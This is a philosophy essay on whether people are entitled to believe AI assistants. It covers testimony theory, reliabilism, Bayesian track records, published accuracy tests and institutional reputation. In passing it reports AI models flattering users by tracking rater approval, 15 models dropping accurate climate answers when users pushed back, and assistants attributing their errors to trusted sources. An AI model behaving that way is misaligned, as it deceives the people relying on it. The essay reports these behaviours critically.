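Burge extended his view to a computer. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, a calculation too long for any person to follow. Some philosophers concluded that belief in the theorem depended on evidence that the computer worked, as belief in an experimental result depends on evidence that the equipment worked. Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). A mathematician relies on her memory of a proof's earlier steps without first testing her memory, and he thought she could rely on the program's output in the same way if nothing suggested a malfunction.

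He later conceded that all belief from testimony depends partly on the senses, since hearers have to perceive the words, but he still held that hearers are entitled by default to believe what they are told. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the computer argument depends on the premise that the machine exercised the same sorts of rational capacities as human mathematicians.

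Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing, because it worked through the cases as they would have done themselves, but nobody has this knowledge of a trained language model. Engineers understand the training procedure, but they generally cannot tell from the finished weights how a model gets from a question about warfarin to the word "bleeding". It may do something like pharmacological reasoning, or it may rely on phrases that often occur together. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having the model write its proof in a form that a simple, well-understood program can check. They can then rely on the checker without knowing how the model found the proof, but the woman has no such checker for advice about painkillers.

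A defender of Burge could fairly reply that brains are opaque too, and that the man talking to the stranger from Spokane never inspected hers. But he had no reason to doubt that a mind lay behind her words. Participants at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) disputed whether one lies behind an assistant's words. Graham examined Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's case that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Yunlong Cao argued that experts can in principle verify any computer algorithm step by step, so the algorithm best explains the output, with no need to attribute intelligence or intentions to the machine. If Cao is right, intelligible text is no longer a sign of a rational source once the reader knows that a computer produced it.

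Even if a model does reason, that is doubtful evidence that it is truthful. Companies often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and people can give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes flattery by such systems as a clean case of accurately tracking the wrong target. The system has learned what raters approve of rather than what is true. A user therefore cannot presume that an assistant's answers aim at the truth merely because it seems to lack a liar's motives, such as an affair to conceal or money to make.

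### The charge of gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker's worry about believing unknown bloggers is the usual form of this charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a stranger case from Jennifer Lackey. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which seems to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but believing it would seem irrational. In one way the notebook is closer to an assistant's answer than the blog is, because the finder knows roughly why people write blogs but has no idea whether aliens use such sentences to report events, tell stories or practise their English.

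Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that default trust was never meant for hearers who would believe anything. They add that hearers must be sensitive to warning signs, a condition Goldberg also uses in his argument about anonymous speech. This is weaker than what Fricker demands, because hearers do not have to collect evidence of reliability beforehand.

How well a hearer meets this condition depends on the source and the subject. A woman who asks her assistant about her own town would probably notice a street in the wrong place, but she might not notice that a fluent answer about blood thinners was wrong. Some philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at detecting false testimony. They use it against reductionists, who expect hearers to look for signs of falsehood, but it also makes Goldberg and Henderson's condition harder to meet. Other researchers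 dispute the evidence.

The two camps are closer on adults than their principles suggest. Fricker came to allow that young children can believe what they hear without positive reasons. Burge wondered, with some exaggeration, whether the default is ever enough on its own for anyone over eleven. By then people have usually learned a great deal about parents, teachers, salesmen and older siblings. They know much less about how language models go wrong, so someone who wants to trust an assistant by default has to rely on the default more than Burge usually needed to.

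### Whether knowing that a machine wrote it is a defeater

If learning that an AI system wrote the warning is a defeater, then, like the leaflet's old date, it is a reason to doubt the source. On Burge's account it is a defeater, at least for a reader with no other grounds for thinking the machine rational. He holds that an entitlement survives in abnormal conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to think them abnormal. Someone who mistakes a machine-written leaflet for a pharmacist's work may therefore be entitled to believe it, even if it is wrong. Once she learns that a machine wrote it, she has reason to question whether its source is rational. Graham defines the normal conditions for understanding speech as those in which human language evolved and in which people learned to talk. For nearly everyone now alive, the speakers in those conditions were human. Those conditions could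 change, since some children are now learning to talk with AI assistants in the house.

Other anti-reductionists could insist that only evidence of unreliability on the topic defeats the default entitlement to believe a speaker. A user who knows that her assistant invents book references should doubt the next reference it gives her, but she has little reason to doubt its warning about a common drug. This seems right if she already has grounds for trusting the assistant about drugs, but it does not show that she was entitled to trust it by default. Deborah Tollefsen likewise declines to extend default trust to groups. The most defensible position is that the label "written by AI" removes the default entitlement but is not evidence against the answer. The reader then has to rely on whatever else she knows, which usually includes the fact that assistants make mistakes at rates that vary with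 the subject.

Nikolaj Pedersen raised a further difficulty at the UC Irvine conference, arguing that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, meaning roughly that they could too easily have been false. His evidence comes from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after pixel changes too small for people to see. The same problem would affect the warfarin warning if a trivial rewording of the question could have produced the opposite advice. That may be unlikely for a well-documented interaction, but a user who asks only once will not learn whether rewording the question changes the answer.

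### What a model inherits from human testimony

An anti-reductionist might instead trust the people whose writing the model learned from. On Burge's view, a hearer's knowledge depends on both her own entitlement and the grounds held by the speaker or someone further back in the chain. In Graham's example, Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas. Rachel knows this partly because Steve knows it, even though she does not acquire his evidence. If pharmacologists' grounds could similarly support a user's belief through a model, the user might know about the bleeding risk without knowing who any of the pharmacologists were.

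Reynolds's concept of answerability provides a way to examine this idea. An output is answerable when a mismatch between it and the facts can affect what a system produces or what people accept. The term does not refer to responsibility. A trained model can have derivative answerability if corrections that people once made against the facts still shape its answers. Training on human writing is not enough. A model trained on dense propaganda would absorb patterns as persistent as those in scientific literature, but those patterns would have been shaped by audience response and party discipline. Warnings about warfarin come from a better source, since doctors who saw patients bleed could correct what others had written.

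A source has live answerability only if newly found conflicts between its answer and the facts can still change that answer. Once training ends, a discovery about a drug cannot change what a model produces from its weights alone. An assistant that looks up documents before answering can take the discovery into account, though it may retrieve an outdated page or one that uses the question's wording but covers a different subject.

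Reynolds predicts that models working from training text alone will do best on subjects with plenty of stable text, and worse on recent events, obscure sources and exact quantities. They may handle a subject well and still invent the quotations and author lists a reader would need to check what they say. They should get the warfarin warning right, but can't be expected to answer correctly about a drug approved last month. Both answers may sound equally confident, so the user isn't entitled to assume that the model has a good connection to the facts, even if it has inherited one.

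John Greco, another speaker at the UC Irvine conference, set out four models of how people come to know things from generative AI, in which the system is an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. He suggested that different models may suit different technologies. Default trust fits most naturally where the system is an agent in its own right. If it is an instrument, the user needs some reason to think it works.

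Edward Mark proposed at the same conference that language models can report what some other speaker would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing such a report if that speaker is an authority on the subject, there is an utterance in which the speaker asserts the claim, and the model reliably reports the content of that utterance. This would give the assistant's warning a human source, although the user may not know who that is. Mark also requires the user to justifiably believe that the model is a reliable reporter, which is the kind of positive reason that default trust was supposed to make unnecessary.

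## The view that a record of accuracy is enough

Edward Mark requires users to have good reason to think a language model reports reliably, and test results could give them that reason. If an assistant has correctly answered hundreds of similar questions, the woman with the headache has evidence that its warning about ibuprofen is true, whoever or whatever is speaking. Hume thought people trust human witnesses on the same kind of evidence.

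### Instruments that produce sentences

A driver who reads a fuel gauge forms an instrument-based belief. According to Alan Millar, she can know how much fuel she has because the fuel causes the needle to move and she can recognise what its position indicates. Ernest Sosa thinks people may trust their senses by default, thanks to evolution, but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they acquire by induction. The more often the gauge proves right, the more support the driver has for trusting it, and eventually she takes its reliability for granted.

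Sosa treats language as an instrument too, because people have no direct access to one another's minds. On his view, even a customer who takes her pharmacist's word relies on an instrument, because she uses his words to learn what he thinks. Goldberg distinguishes more sharply between believing a person and believing an instrument. He holds that only epistemic agents, who can form beliefs well or badly, are open to full normative assessment. That affects whom the driver may blame for a wrong reading, but not how well the gauge's record supports her belief.

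In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs acquired from a chatbot are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. Theories of instruments deal with the reliability of the instrument and of the user's eyesight, but a chatbot's user comes to believe a statement in ordinary language. Theories of testimony deal with such statements but assume a human source. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from sentences that come from a non-human source. He also objects that Sosa never explains how users find out that an instrument has been right.

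Like his later concept of AI-testimony, the new category doesn't help anyone decide when to believe a chatbot. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), similarly criticizes inventing concepts for AI. It proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without asserting that they are. Someone choosing between two assistants could then use what philosophers already know about choosing between two experts. On either approach, testers can mark an assistant's sentences right or wrong. The more serious difference from a gauge is that a gauge measures one quantity, while an assistant answers questions on almost anything and may be good at some subjects and bad at others.

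### Reliability without an explanation

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Alvin Goldman gave the classic statement of this view in 1979. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and called their version computational reliabilism. A weather simulation may involve far more steps than anyone could follow, so scientists cannot justify its results by checking each step. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable.

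They describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can vary its assumptions to see whether the results still hold. They can also consider how well such simulations have done in the past, and draw on experts' knowledge of the field.

Only part of this applies to a language model, which contains no equations about blood clotting to check. But testers can compare its answers with the medical literature, reword a question to see whether the answer changes, and count its past successes. Durán and Karin Jongsma later made a similar case for medical AI, but added that a reliable result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

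Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) take up the same idea in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Citing Goldman, they argue that a system can give justified outputs without intentions or an understanding of truth, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. But besides competence, they want people to be able to check and refute a system's claims, and they want the system to behave well as a source, for example by conveying how uncertain it is.

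A strict reliabilist would say the woman's belief about ibuprofen is justified if her assistant is reliable on such questions, even if she has never seen a test of it. A reductionist would say she needs evidence of that reliability herself. The reductionist's demand is harder to meet, but it gives her something she can use, because she cannot decide whether to believe an answer based on reliability she knows nothing about.

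### Credible advisers

Jörg Löschke, a philosopher at the University of Stuttgart, thinks a source that people treat as an adviser needs to be more than reliable. In *Credible LLMs* (2025), he describes a climber who has only an old rope to get down a mountain before dark. She relies on the rope because she would otherwise freeze, but it gives her no reason to descend, whereas advice is supposed to give people reasons.

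The example shows only that people sometimes rely on things they have no evidence for. If the climber had seen the rope hold a hundred heavier people, she would have a good reason to believe it would hold her. A record of correct answers gives a user the same kind of reason to believe the next one.

Löschke proposes that people judge language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness. A trustworthy adviser, such as a good friend, cares about the person asking and may tell her what to do, all things considered. A credible expert knows the subject and aims at the truth, but leaves the decision to others. During the pandemic, virologists could estimate how many people would die without a lockdown, while politicians had to weigh those deaths against the harm to schoolchildren. Löschke thinks that models cannot aim at the truth, since they have no mental states, so he looks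 for behaviour that could take the place of that aim. A credible model would present information without steering the user, tell her things she did not want to hear, and make clear where its expertise ends. Testers can measure all of this, so his proposal mostly extends what a good record should cover.

Löschke also favours the total evidence view for AI, on which a hearer should add an expert's answer to her own reasons. Preemptionists say that the answer should replace those reasons, and an example shows why. Suppose that an assistant gets 94 of 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines right, and that a user overrules it on the ten answers she finds least plausible. She does better than she would by accepting every answer only if all six of its mistakes are among those ten. A pharmacist might pick out all six, but most customers would not. Löschke's main reason for the total evidence view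 is that people should keep control of their decisions, but they can do that while accepting a source's word on the facts.

### From a record to an expected accuracy

Suppose a tester asks an assistant 100 questions about medicines and it gets 95 right. To judge how far to trust the next answer, a user has to start with some opinion of the assistant's accuracy before the test. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate of accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, the probability density of each rate *p* after the test is proportional to *p*⁹⁵(1 − *p*)⁵. Averaging the rates with these weights gives an expected accuracy of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. For this test, the expected accuracy is 96/102, or about 0.94.

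The formula in effect adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to the record, so it affects short records most. The pharmacist was right about an antibiotic and some eye drops, and those two successes alone give an expected accuracy of only 3/4. His customer has other reasons to trust him, such as his licence, but his track record with her is much weaker evidence than the assistant's test.

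Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions were easy and 20 were hard, and that the assistant got 79 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones right. The total is still 95, but the expected accuracy is 80/82, or about 0.98, for easy questions and only 17/22, or about 0.77, for hard ones. The estimate for hard questions is rough because there were only 20 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.92. If the question about warfarin is hard, the overall figure of 0.94 is much too high. If half of a user's questions are hard, the user should expect an accuracy of about 0.87.

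This is an example of the reference-class problem. Every question belongs to many classes, and a source can have a different record in each. The woman's question belongs with questions about medicines, about drug interactions and about blood thinners, and with questions from laypeople who don't mention their age or dose. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But each narrowing leaves fewer cases to count, and the narrowest class contains only her question, whose answer nobody has checked yet. Reliabilists call their version of this difficulty the generality problem. Answering medical questions may be a reliable process for an assistant even though answering questions about newly approved blood thinners is not.

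How accurate a source needs to be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the assistant wrongly warns her against ibuprofen, she misses out on one painkiller, but if it wrongly says that the drugs are safe together, she could have a serious bleed. With an expected accuracy of 0.77, it would be sensible to follow a warning but rash to act on an assurance that the drugs are safe.

### The records that exist

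Much of the public testing of assistants concerns news and elections. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) provides a useful baseline. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 core questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with sources, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

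The rates varied widely by question. Excluding problems with sources, the journalists found significant faults in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and detailed figures.

A larger test followed in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and scored 12,542 answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Because the judges sometimes disagreed with the experts, ChatGPT's exact rate is less certain than its large lead over the others.

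Several groups tested what chatbots tell voters ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers general questions about voting. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) draws on 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the project's October figures for questions about how to vote. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026, and CyberScoop reported the results of the group's later tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's figure for elections.

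| Tester | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share of answers at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | General questions about voting, in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | How to vote | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| States United Democracy Center | Election questions in three states, two models | Error | 0% |
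| States United Democracy Center | Candidates in primaries for governor, ChatGPT only | Incomplete list | 88.9% |

These figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of questions and use different standards of error. A list of candidates can omit the one a voter wanted even if every name on it is correct. ISD judged that only 12% of the answers it tested could have seriously misled a voter, since many of the others were merely incomplete.

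The ranking of the products varied less than their accuracy rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in ISD's test, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. In the October data from Innovating for the Public Good, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in ten and Claude one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of those findings. A voter could reasonably use such tests to choose between chatbots, even if she doubted the exact rates.

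She might also want to compare chatbots with whatever she would use instead. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes such a comparison, which NPR and the rating company NewsGuard ran in August 2026. They put 30 questions built on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, asking, for instance, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

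Forecasting provides a different kind of record. The forecasting website Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The bots cannot have learned the answers in training, and anyone can later check what happened. Because the forecasts are probabilities, the scoring also penalises overconfidence.

If bots matched the professionals on such questions, that would be strong evidence that machines can forecast as well as skilled people, but weaker evidence that the assistant on a particular user's phone can, because the scores measure only the bots that took part.

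### Whether test questions resemble users' questions

Testers ask questions they can mark, usually in a standard form. The broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study took their core questions from real audience questions, but they told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated a test of more than 22,000 questions about British government services from official web pages, but real citizens may leave out the detail that the answer depends on. ODI also found large variation in quality, with "long tails" that undermine trust, so a good average can hide some very poor answers.

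The wording of a prompt can also change a chatbot's answer. Forum AI gave the chatbots two prompts, one saying that voter identification laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT's answer changed to match the prompt, so a tester who used only one of them would have been misled.

Real conversations also continue after the first answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate, then abandoned them when users pushed back. A test that scores only first answers would not have detected this. If the woman replies that her sister takes both drugs without trouble, she can learn little from her assistant's record on first answers about what it will say next.

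This objection limits what a record can show but doesn't make it useless. Testers can add follow-up questions, vary the wording and collect questions from real users. Until they do, a user should give more weight to tests that more closely resemble her own use. For example, accuracy on questions about voter registration is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about painkillers.

### Errors that users never discover

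Sosa's account works well for the driver, because if her gauge is badly wrong, she will find out when she runs out of petrol. People who use assistants often get no such correction. If the woman avoids ibuprofen and has no bleed, she has not confirmed the warning, since she might not have had one even if she had taken it.

Personal experience can produce an inflated record of accuracy. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, gets ten wrong answers, and notices only two of them. If she counts the other 98 answers as correct, she will expect an accuracy of 99/102, or about 0.97. The correct count gives 91/102, or about 0.89. Asking more questions will not fix this, because unnoticed mistakes accumulate along with the correct answers.

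Many of the mistakes that Forum AI found would be easy to miss, such as stock prices that were wrong by a few dollars and dates that were wrong by one day. Gemini gave the rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas as 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. A reader who asked because they didn't know the figure could easily have missed the mistake.

The assistant's manner does little to help a user spot such answers. Marchal and colleagues cite studies showing that models often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and tend to be overconfident. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. A user therefore cannot assume that an assistant will decline to answer questions on subjects it handles badly.

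Independent testers can find the errors that users miss, because they look up the right answers. But a user who relies on their results is relying on the testers' testimony. This is reasonable, because testers such as the BBC have names, publish their methods and can lose their reputations, and a few of them can check far more answers than any user could. So a user who relies on a record of accuracy usually still has to trust identifiable people, though she trusts them about the assistant's accuracy instead of the fact about ibuprofen.

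### Whether the next answer comes from the same source

Statisticians often explain this kind of inference with the example of drawing balls from an urn. If 95 of the first 100 balls are white, the person drawing can expect the next one to be white, provided nobody has swapped the urn. Likewise, a speaker's record supports a prediction about the next answer only if that answer comes from the same process as the answers testers checked.

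Some variation is harmless, because a rate of accuracy already allows for the randomness in an assistant's choice of words. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes mostly accurate answers with some inconsistencies. A user who got a correct answer on Monday therefore has good but incomplete evidence about Sunday's answer to the same question. A tester who asks each question once can estimate average accuracy but cannot tell which questions get inconsistent answers.

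The facts can also change while the model stays the same. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. A model that gave the right benefit rate in March can give the same figure in May and be wrong, so its past accuracy is weaker evidence that its new answers are correct.

Companies change the systems too. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT had begun using voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with election officials. Tests from before that date may understate how well ChatGPT answered voters in November. When the BBC repeated its test of assistants in 2025, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. But systems can also get worse. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of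 the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

Published figures can outlast the systems they describe. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the EBU and BBC results, which came from answers more than a year old. How much a user should discount an old record depends on how often the system behind the name changes. Marchal and colleagues suggest that public logs could record significant updates to models. The woman would learn from such a log that a test no longer described her assistant, but she would not know how accurate the new version was until somebody tested it.

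## The view that an institution can take the speaker's place

A company can change the system behind an assistant faster than outsiders can test it, but the company itself usually stays the same. A user who has seen no track record for the new version might still trust it because the company had strong reasons to check it before release. People already trust newspapers and weather services this way, mostly without knowing which employee wrote what they read.

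### Unknown reporters and their editors

Goldberg argues that someone reading a *New York Times* article by an unfamiliar journalist probably still thinks her highly reliable because the paper goes to great lengths to protect its reputation, both in hiring journalists and in editing their work. For the same reason, he thinks the paper deserves more belief than the *National Enquirer*, an American gossip tabloid. Readers may never think about these safeguards, but their confidence would be misplaced if the paper sacked its editors.

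Goldberg suggests that a similar arrangement could make anonymous claims believable. In his "security wall" model, a person or group keeps the speaker's name from the public and lets through only speakers or claims that deserve belief. This works if readers take the people who run the wall to back whatever gets through, and can hold them responsible for it. A newspaper does something like this when it quotes an unnamed official, because an editor who knows the official's name and job can judge the source when readers can't.

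Editors normally read an article before the paper prints it, but nobody at an AI company reads the warning about ibuprofen before the woman with the headache does. Instead, staff train the model and test a sample of its answers in advance, and they may add automatic filters for dangerous content. The company is like a newspaper that hires its reporters carefully and then prints whatever they send in. Such a paper might be accurate, but its readers would be relying on its hiring alone. They would also be at risk if a reporter attributed her own mistakes to a more trusted paper, as AI assistants sometimes attribute theirs to more trusted sources.

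### When the group is the speaker

A newspaper article still has a reporter who wrote it, but some institutional statements have no individual author. Townsend's *The Epistemology of Collective Testimony* (2021) describes a July 2014 press conference at which Benedicte Bjørnland, speaking for the Norwegian police, announced a serious and credible threat of a terrorist attack within days. Townsend argues that the police service was the speaker and Bjørnland its mouthpiece, so the service would have done nothing wrong even if she had no opinion of her own about the threat.

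He then imagines that one expert decides whether the threat is serious, a second whether it is credible and a third whether it is imminent. Each privately disagrees with the others but accepts their authority on the questions they were assigned. Nobody in the service believes the whole announcement, yet the public has good reason to believe it, because the service has divided the work sensibly among competent people.

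This example helps explain Tollefsen's argument in *Group testimony* (2007) that hearers need grounds for believing a group, but do not have to get them by monitoring its members one by one. They can monitor the competence and trustworthiness of the group itself, and use what they already know about groups of that kind. Someone who investigated the three Norwegian experts separately would learn nothing about the rule that combined their judgements. Much of the announcement's reliability depends on that rule, because three excellent experts could produce a bad announcement if the service combined their views badly. An outsider can more easily find out how often the service's past alerts proved right and whether it admits its mistakes.

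Tollefsen also holds that people who rely on someone's word presuppose that the speaker has "a steady mind", and she thinks groups can have one. Her example is a panel of geneticists that reported in 1956 on the dangers of radiation. The members disagreed substantially about the risks but thought the public needed a single account, so they debated, redrafted and voted until everyone could sign. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, she asks whether an online encyclopedia can also be a group speaker.

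Townsend objects that a group can settle on a view for reasons unrelated to the truth. The geneticists were deciding which claims to let stand as the panel's view, and a group might let a claim stand out of politeness or for money. Suppose the police face severe budget cuts, which the government will drop if the country seems to be under threat. The senior officers agree to treat the latest threat as credible, and they announce that it is. Jennifer Lackey, discussing a similar case, says that the group is lying. Townsend is willing to grant that the group believes its announcement, but he points out that a belief adopted for such a reason gives nobody else a reason to share it. The same applies to a company that trains its assistant to give one consistent answer on a disputed subject. The consistency makes the answer look like a settled view, but the company may have chosen it for commercial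 reasons.

Lackey avoids the question of what groups believe by asking only whether their statements are reliable. In her example, Sam, a spokesperson for the UN Population Commission, combines figures from different members and announces that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising. No member has seen both sets of figures. Lackey allows several ways to judge Sam's reliability, including Sam's own record and the record of everyone who has held the post.

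Users of an assistant can similarly look at the current model's record or at the record of all the models that the company has released. Only the company's record still applies when the model changes, but it usually covers few models. If testers found a company's first five models accurate about medicines, the formula used earlier for test questions, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86, that the sixth will be accurate too. Thousands of correct answers from the fifth model would barely change this figure, because they all come from one release.

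### Whether a group can give its word

On Lackey's account, a police announcement is much like a thermometer reading. Katherine Hawley accepts this consequence for groups. According to Townsend, Hawley sees no particular reason to think that a group invites people to take its word, and thinks nothing important is lost by asking only whether its internal mechanisms tend to produce true statements. If Hawley is right, a company's assistant is at no special disadvantage compared with its press office.

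*Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, by Faulkner (2018), describes Miranda Fricker's example of a committee that reports on the health risks of common food additives. A citizen believes the report, then learns that the food companies under scrutiny had influenced the committee. Fricker says that the committee has betrayed him, not merely misinformed him, because, in her view, the members of such a body jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy about the questions in its remit.

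Faulkner replies that most learning from groups does not involve trust of this kind, in which the speaker is honest because the hearer needs the truth. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time from his daily walk, but he did not walk to inform them, so he would not have betrayed them by staying at home. People often use an institution's statements in much the same way. Townsend's variation on the police case supports this point, although he uses it to criticise Lackey. If the police email the prime minister about a threat and somebody leaks the email, the public can learn of the threat just as she does, even though the police were not addressing them.

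An institution, including an AI company, can give people good grounds for belief without giving them its word. A joint commitment would also give them a body that has agreed to answer to them if it is wrong.

### Authors who cannot answer for the whole

Large scientific collaborations are a good test of whether naming everybody involved secures this kind of accountability, because their papers list every author. John Hardwig's best-known example, which Faulkner retells, is a 1980s physics experiment that measured how long charm particles last. It took 99 physicists and about 280 person-years of work. The team had to build equipment, modify the accelerator at Stanford and analyse a vast amount of data, and no member had all the skills needed to justify the result.

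Hardwig thought this meant that either people can know the result without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He preferred the second option because it keeps the traditional idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it. Faulkner takes a position between the two, on which knowledge can belong to a chain of people taken together without there being a collective knower, so we need not suppose that the chain has a mind.

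Faulkner's argument draws on a study of navigation aboard the USS *Palau*, an American warship, before satellite positioning. As the ship approached port, a team of eight took bearings on three landmarks and measured the depth every three minutes, and a plotter marked the position on a chart. Faulkner imagines a paranoid plotter who is convinced that all depth measurements are wrong. The plotter would not believe his own report, but if he followed the procedure correctly, the head of navigation could still learn from him where the ship was.

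An assistant's answer about warfarin also draws on many people's work, and it too may be correct although nobody at the company believes it or has even considered it. But the navigators could show a doubtful captain each bearing and how the plotter combined them, whereas the company's engineers can show a user how they trained the model, which does not by itself show why this answer is right.

Accountability can break down in science as well. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla discuss projects whose members work in different places and disciplines without close central control. These researchers constantly make judgement calls, including how to balance the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing something real. Their interests and values affect these decisions, and different groups may weigh the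 risks differently.

Suppose forty hospitals take part in a trial of a blood thinner, and doctors must decide whether a large bruise counts as a bleed. Some count doubtful cases because they worry about patients' safety, while others leave them out because they are used to seeing such bruises. The published bleeding rate mixes the two policies in unknown proportions. A critic can find every doctor's name on the paper, but each doctor can answer only for their own hospital, and none can say what the overall rate would have been under a single policy.

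Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla propose that collaborations build a social model of the project, which describes how participants' interests and values could have affected their methods. In the bleeding trial, this might mean recording each hospital's policy on doubtful bruises and checking whether the result depended on it. Like Tollefsen, they focus on how the group works. Longer lists of names would not help with this. A user would learn much more from an account of what the company told the raters to reward than from a full list of the engineers and raters who helped to build an assistant.

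### What a good name is worth

Besides knowing how an institution works, we need to know why the people running it would bother to run it well. Economists have studied this as a problem about reputation. David Kreps, in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), pointed out that someone who deals with strangers only once has little reason to honour their trust, but a firm's name can outlast its owners. An owner near retirement can sell the firm for more if customers still trust it, so she has a reason to treat them honestly until she leaves.

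A simple calculation shows when such an incentive is strong enough. Suppose a company earns 1 unit of profit in every period in which customers trust it. It could gain an extra 5 now through a lapse, such as releasing a model without paying for proper tests of its medical answers. If customers find out, they leave for good. Companies usually value later profits less than immediate ones, so suppose that profit in each period is worth 0.9 times as much to this company as profit in the period before. Economists call this number the discount factor. The future profit at stake is then worth

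0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

Since 9 is more than 5, honesty is more profitable. A company that is short of money or racing a rival might have a discount factor of 0.8. Its future profit would then be worth only 4, so honesty would be less profitable.

The calculation also assumes that customers notice every lapse and blame the right company. If they notice and trace only 40% of lapses, the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and the lapse is profitable. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of detection is above 5/9, or about 56%.

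This is a serious difficulty for AI companies, because users miss many of the errors in the answers they receive. A lapse that causes thousands of wrong answers is more likely to be discovered than a single wrong answer, but only if users compare notes or somebody investigates. Independent testers make detection more likely, which gives companies a reason to be careful and so helps protect even users who have never heard of the tests. But detection doesn't threaten a company if its customers will stay anyway, for instance because their employer chose the assistant.

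A valuable name can also end up attached to a worse product. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Steven Tadelis modelled a market in which firms can buy and sell names without customers noticing. He proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, because customers would then trust those names so much that bad firms would want them too. Users are in a similar position when a company replaces a model and they cannot see the change. The company keeps its name, though, and still has a reputation to lose, which is a reason to expect it to choose the replacement carefully. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems may also need a new assessment after a substantial modification.

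Reputation works least well when people can easily change their names. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online settings in which anyone can behave badly and return under a new name. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment from those with established reputations. Honest newcomers have to accept it too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have just changed their names.

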